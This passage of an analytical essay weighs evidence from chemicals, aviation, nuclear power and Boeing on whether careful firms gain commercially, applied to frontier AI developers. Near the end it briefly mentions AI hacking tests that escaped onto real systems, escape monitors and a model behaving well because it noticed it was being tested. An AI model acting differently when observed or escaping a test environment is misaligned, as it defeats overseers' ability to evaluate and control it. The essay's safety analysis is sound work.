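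Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this shared blame in the American chemical industry. They collected newspaper reports of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which somebody was hurt or killed, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market, using the year or so of trading before the accident, and then calculated

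abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b describe the firm's normal behaviour. If a is zero and b is 1.2, and the shares fall by 0.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is −1.7%. Barnett and King added up these returns over the five days after each accident.

The firm responsible for an average accident, which injured three or four employees, lost about 1.4% of its value. A death cost it a further 2.6%. Other firms with a plant in the same line of business also lost value, and the size of their loss changed over time.

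| Period | Share of the data | Loss at other firms after an average accident |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 17% | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began, 1990–2000 | 79% | Negligible |

In the middle period, a firm could expect to lose 1.1% of its value because of a competitor's accident, or $110 million for a firm worth $10 billion. Firms at fault lost 1.4% on average over the whole two decades, although they may have lost more than that in the middle period. When the two losses are so close, a careful firm gains little advantage over a careless one.

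Responsible Care, the industry's programme of self-regulation, appears to have changed this. Before it began, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other firms by roughly one percentage point more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards the extra damage disappeared, but members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. As Barnett and King describe it, each firm contained the effects of its own accidents, and the whole industry benefited.

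This is puzzling because King and Lenox had earlier found no sign that members cut their pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggest that the programme worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and helped emergency services after accidents, so an accident at a familiar plant may have alarmed people less. Barnett and King did not observe this communication directly.

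The results need some caution. Only 4% of the data come from before Bhopal, so the increase after the disaster is measured against only a handful of accidents. The study has 30,751 observations, but hundreds of them describe the same few days after the same accident, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Concern about Bhopal might also have faded by itself. Barnett and King tested for a gradual decline and found no significant one, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

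Other cited research also found that product recalls can hurt competitors. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by about 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

If AI developers had a joint safety body that inspected its members and published what it found, an accident would do more harm to the careless company and less to its careful rivals. A body that mainly reassured people would protect the careful companies just as well, but it might also shelter the careless one from the reaction it deserved. Researchers can't yet use share prices to measure how much blame AI developers share, because Anthropic had no listed shares when the break-ins became public, and Google's and Meta's prices depend mostly on advertising.

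### When an accident sorts firms by care

Outsiders can punish a careless developer only if they can find out about its accidents. Robotaxis crash in front of witnesses, yet Cruise kept the worst part of its crash out of its first public account. Most of what the public knows about the AI break-ins comes from the developers. If developers start losing customers for being candid, those that disclose the least will look the safest. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, particularly if developers also had to report how many tests they ran, the equivalent of the mileage that only Waymo discloses.

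For an accident to punish a careless developer, people must also be able to trace it to that developer. When a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California's regulators knew that the car was Cruise's. When an AI agent leaks a hospital's records, the fault could lie with the developer, with the hospital that gave the agent too much access, or with an attacker who tricked it. The fault is even harder to trace if the agent runs on an open-weight model that somebody else has modified. Each party will blame the others, and a careful developer may be unable to prove that it was not at fault.

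For an accident to favour careful companies, the rest of the industry also has to survive it. Barnett and King note that, when they wrote, American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, so the best-run operators lost their chance to expand along with the worst. Customers also need another supplier, which Boeing's customers largely lacked after two of its airliners crashed. Careful companies are therefore most likely to benefit from fairly small accidents that leave competitors in business, and least likely to benefit from the catastrophes that most worry safety researchers. If an AI system disabled a power grid, the government might well shut down every frontier developer, including Anthropic, regardless of their safety records.

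Grok's failures met all three conditions, and xAI still raised its money. Even when everyone can see and trace an accident, the developer is punished only if somebody has the power and the motive to act, such as a regulator that can suspend a permit or customers who were harmed. They also have to act quickly. GM closed Cruise 14 months after the crash, and Uber took 33 months to give up its unit. OpenAI replaced Astra after about ten weeks, so a careless AI developer could release several more models and sign up many customers before such a slow punishment took effect.

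## Whether safer firms do better in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries

Which company has an accident depends so much on luck that a few cases can't show whether careful companies do better on average. Economists have used decades of records from many firms in nuclear power, aviation and ordinary workplaces to compare safety with profit, output and survival. Other researchers have studied a few organisations that were already unusually safe.

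### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could easily have had disasters but had not. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. As Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they chose the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). This work produced the idea of the high-reliability organisation.

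The researchers found that these organisations made routine decisions through the hierarchy, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem decided, whatever their rank. Managers left operational choices to people close to the work and stepped in only when they saw that something was about to go wrong. Staff trained continuously. On the carriers, a second crew member watched many tasks, and crews had twenty kinds of communication device, so warnings could get through in several ways.

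In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed such findings into five habits: watching constantly for possible failure, being slow to accept simple explanations, monitoring operations closely, investing in the ability to recover, and deferring to expertise.

A frontier developer could adopt all of these. But none of the organisations in the classic cases had to win customers from a rival. The Navy does not sell flights, the FAA is the only controller of American airspace, and PG&E was a regulated utility with its own territory. These cases show that an organisation can be both very safe and very good at a difficult job, but they can't show that safety helps it beat a competitor.

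Rochlin later listed criteria that set these organisations apart. One was that they cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity, because an error would be so serious. Another was that they avoid learning by trial and error, because the first error might leave them no chance to try again. An AI developer can trade safety for capacity by shortening a round of tests, and it learns largely by trial and error.

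Roberts acknowledges that most research on high-reliability organisations picks them because they seem reliable. If staff at unreliable organisations also train continuously and cross-check each other's work, those practices may not explain the difference in reliability. Under the early definition, an organisation was highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would meet that definition even if one of its planes crashed every month.

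The research also covered only parts of organisations. PG&E owned one of the model nuclear plants but evidently did not run its gas pipelines to the same standard. In 2010 one of them exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. An AI developer with an excellent incident team could likewise have lower standards elsewhere.

### Perrow, Sagan and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the Three Mile Island accident that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He attributed this to a combination of two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody expects or immediately understands. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, so operators have little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal"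 and argued that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

He also warned that safety devices can reduce safety by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, yet he found many near misses. He argued that leaders always have goals besides safety, that backups can fail together, and that people who fear blame hide the errors their organisation needs to learn from.

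An AI developer's backup safety checks also protect less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a developer has two checks, and 1% of attacks get past each one. If the checks fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of the attacks that get past the first check also get past the second, one in 200 gets through, 50 times as many. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the seal that failed, but the cold disabled both. Managers had been more willing to launch because they trusted the backup.

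Defenders of the high-reliability research reply that some organisations go for decades with very few serious accidents, so some of what they do must be preventing them. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the evidence doesn't settle the argument. Perrow's scheme puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in its most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. It treats manufacturing as far less dangerous, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The near misses Sagan describes could mean that the armed forces were lucky or that their defences worked.

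The high-reliability cases have the opposite problem, because they were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Engineers chose that design, but loosely coupled systems are often less efficient.

Leveson and colleagues recommend removing a hazard before adding backups against it. In the AI hacking tests that reached real systems in 2026, a test network with no physical link to the outside would have removed the hazard, while a monitor for escapes would have added another component that could fail.

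Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the people in the classic cases understood their technology almost completely and that safety was often their main goal. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel flights in bad weather without much consequence. However, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations at sea as the least stable of their cases, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a carrier's crew is under pressure to launch quickly but doesn't lose customers to a competitor if it waits an hour.

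### Injuries and survival in Oregon

Studies of ordinary firms can address competition directly, but safer firms can be more successful for several reasons. Safety can save or earn money, profit can pay for safety, or good managers can produce both. Safety gives a firm a competitive advantage only in the first case. In the last, a firm that copied only the safety measures would gain nothing commercially.

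The largest study, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Mark Pagell and colleagues, 2020), found that safer organisations were less likely to survive. It followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. It measured safety by disabling injury claims, which cover injuries that keep a worker off the job for at least three days or are likely to be permanent. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

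Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The effect was strongest in large, old companies, which could best afford precautions. Companies with more than 100 employees and injury claims were more likely to survive than similar companies without claims, until claims passed about $9 million a quarter, which hardly any company would reach. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing firms.

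Pagell and colleagues could not establish why companies with claims lasted longer, so these results do not show that dangerous workplaces help companies survive. A company that lasts 20 years has more chances to record an injury than one that closes after two. If every company had a 10% chance of a claim each year, 88% of those lasting 20 years would have at least one claim, compared with 19% of those lasting two, though all were equally safe. The study had quarterly claims data, which researchers can use to correct for this. A full order book is harder to correct for, because it helps a company survive and also leads to overtime and tired workers.

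The random inspections in California covered far fewer firms but are a better test of cause and effect. They reduced injuries without any detectable loss of business. Together, the two studies suggest that an ordinary firm can often become safer without threatening its survival, but also that it can survive for a long time without becoming safer. The second finding is some evidence against the view that competition removes careless companies.

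Pressure from investors can also make a workplace more dangerous. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* describes research by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, who found more injuries at American companies whose managers were struggling to meet earnings forecasts. They linked the increase to heavier workloads. Anthropic has had to report to public shareholders only since November 2026, so its exposure to this pressure is new.

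### Airlines that could afford to be safe

Aviation has better accident records than most industries, because an airline can hardly hide a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether profit affected safety. Her measure of profit was the operating margin, the share of revenue left before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin, so that the cost of an accident would not count as its cause. In simplified form, her model was

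expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors),

where the other factors included the length of flights, flying abroad and flying in Alaska. A negative b means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would therefore have about 7% fewer accidents, or roughly 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. Chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 7% of the time, so this estimate on its own is suggestive rather than firm.

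The estimated link between profit and safety was stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison should have removed most of the link if it existed only because some airlines were better managed than others. Her results therefore favour the idea that profit pays for safety. Management could still explain part of the link, because a new chief executive could improve both profit and safety at the same airline.

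Higher profits were clearly associated with fewer accidents among smaller airlines, but not among the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money or stricter FAA supervision.

Rose also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reported incidents at large ones. She cautions that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so the incident figures are less reliable than the accident figures.

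A later study suggests that safety does not always rise with profit. Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to his university, BYU. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Airlines were most at risk when they were close to the goal, where a small saving could determine whether they met it. Similarly, in the racing model, a team takes more risk when a rival is only slightly ahead or behind.

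If profit pays for safety, an AI developer may be careful because it is successful. A developer short of money might fully agree with Anthropic's policy and still be unable to afford a delay like the one with Mythos.

### Reactors sold to competitive firms

The most direct evidence of how competition affects safety comes from nuclear power. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

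*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities had sold with changes at those they had kept. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others. The fall of 0.2 at the others represents the industry-wide trend, so the estimated effect of the sale is the remaining fall of 0.2. This method works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

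Hausman found that the reactors that had been sold had fewer emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers were exposed to less radiation. These reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points according to earlier research. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed that output rose after the sales.

Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance because an unsafe plant is expensive to own. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses money every hour it stands idle. Taylor and Wolak calculated a loss of $40,000 an hour at ordinary prices, so a ten-day shutdown would cost $9.6 million before any repairs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

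Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer distinguishable from chance when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Competition does not appear to have harmed routine safety at these reactors and may have improved it.

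Hausman emphasises that her explanation holds only if the regulator is strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She also points out that the data cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, that an owner would not pay the full cost of one, and that the owner of a plant near closure has less to gain from repairs. Similarly, a developer about to replace a model has less to gain from fixing it, unless the successor would have the same fault.

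Entergy, which owned reactors, compared the performance of American nuclear plants from 1997 to 1999. ISHN's *Safety pays in the nuclear industry* reports that the plants with the fewest safety violations ran closer to full capacity and cost less to operate. But well-managed plants would probably do better on all these measures even if safety had no effect on cost, so Entergy's figures are weaker evidence than Hausman's.

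### Boeing's decline

Boeing is an example of a company that lost a strong engineering culture. Many people date the change to 1997, when Boeing bought its struggling rival McDonnell Douglas and several of that company's executives took senior posts at Boeing. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's chief executive in 2003, said he had intended Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main factories, to Chicago. Between 2013 and early 2019 it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares.

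In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that used much less fuel. It sold very fast, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because that would be quicker.

The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing wanted pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and left MCAS out of their manuals. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to MCAS. Boeing told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version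 differed in important ways.

In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The MAX kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

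| | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Airbus's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 69% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 78% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 69% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 57% |

Boeing's penalty for the MAX was large but came late. In 2018, 21 years after the merger, the company made a profit of more than $10 billion on record revenue. By early March 2019 its share price had nearly tripled in a little over two years, so investors who sold then did very well. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million.

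Boeing lost about $36 billion from 2019 to 2024. The 737 MAX crashes were only one cause. The pandemic stopped most air travel in 2020, and Boeing also lost money on military contracts and a long strike. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA.

After the crashes, Boeing promised to rebuild its safety culture. On 5 January 2024, nearly five years after the second crash, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA limited Boeing's production, and the following month a group of experts described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had lost its safety culture over many years, and money and public disgrace had not quickly restored it. This fits the argument that rivals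 cannot buy such a culture either.

Yet Boeing survived, and in 2025 it began to recover. It delivered 600 aircraft, its most since 2018, and won 1,173 net orders to Airbus's 889. The American government helped by including Boeing aircraft in trade agreements. That November, a judge dismissed the criminal case at the Justice Department's request.

Airlines could not easily leave Boeing, because only Boeing and Airbus make large airliners in quantity. At the end of 2024 Airbus had unfilled orders for about 8,700 aircraft, more than 11 years of production at that year's rate. An airline that switched to Airbus would have joined the back of that queue and had to retrain its pilots and mechanics.

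Airbus gained less from Boeing's trouble with the 737 MAX than one might expect. It delivered slightly fewer aircraft in 2025 than in 2018, because of the pandemic and shortages of engines and parts. Its market share rose mainly because Boeing delivered less, while Airbus, which had not built the MAX, still had aircraft to sell. This does not show that good governance won, because Airbus had agreed in January 2020 to pay €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States.

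### Which conditions AI developers share

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the conditions that shaped these industries also hold for frontier developers.

| Condition | Reactors and airliners | Frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Designs stay in use for decades | Developers replace leading models within months | No |
| Repeated operations | Tens of millions of similar flights a year | Far more requests, but much more varied | Partly |
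| Known hazards | Engineers know most of the ways a system can fail | Some are familiar, others arrive with new abilities | Partly |
| Licensing | A regulator approves designs and can stop operations | No federal licence in the United States | No |
| Slow entry | A new airliner takes the better part of a decade | Followers trail by months | No |

Dulac and colleagues thought the space shuttle was a better guide to new technology than air traffic control, which had remained essentially the same for 30 years. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could be critical, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, which let it fly with problems engineers had not completely resolved. A frontier developer that releases a model it only partly understands is in a similar position. It can copy the carriers' willingness to listen to junior experts, but not their near-complete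 knowledge of the equipment.

Rapid change also makes outside audits less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It suggests that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically and monitor fast-moving ones continuously.

Repetition should help AI developers, who can collect more experience in a day than an airline collects in years. If a system handles N independent requests without a serious failure, its true failure rate p is probably below 3/N, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^N, would be only about 5%. A billion safe requests would suggest a rate below three in a billion. But this calculation assumes that future requests resemble past ones, and attackers look for requests that nobody has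 tried. The count must also start again with each new model.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of older industries apply to AI despite its novelty. They expect AI disasters to come from hazards that people already knew about, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did. This is persuasive for failures such as connecting a hacking test to the internet, which any safety engineer would recognise as a hazard, but less so for a model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested. They set aside catastrophic risks from future AI as a distraction from the harms of real systems, so their argument does not cover the dangers that most worry frontier developers.

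The absence of licensing in AI matters more for the commercial question. Regulators did most of the damage to Boeing by grounding the MAX and later limiting production, and the reactor owners in Hausman's study had to fear that a regulator would close their plants. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

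Boeing's customers had no ready alternative, whereas most businesses that pay Anthropic seem to pay OpenAI as well and could move much of their work within weeks. An AI developer whose models damage its customers' files or leak their data should therefore lose business much sooner than Boeing did. But customers can leave just as quickly when a careful developer delays a release, and that developer has no 11-year queue of orders to protect it during the delay.

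The reactor owners also had a financial reason to be careful that AI developers often lack. Events that endangered the public usually also stopped the plant from earning money. An AI developer loses income this way only when a fault takes its own service offline.
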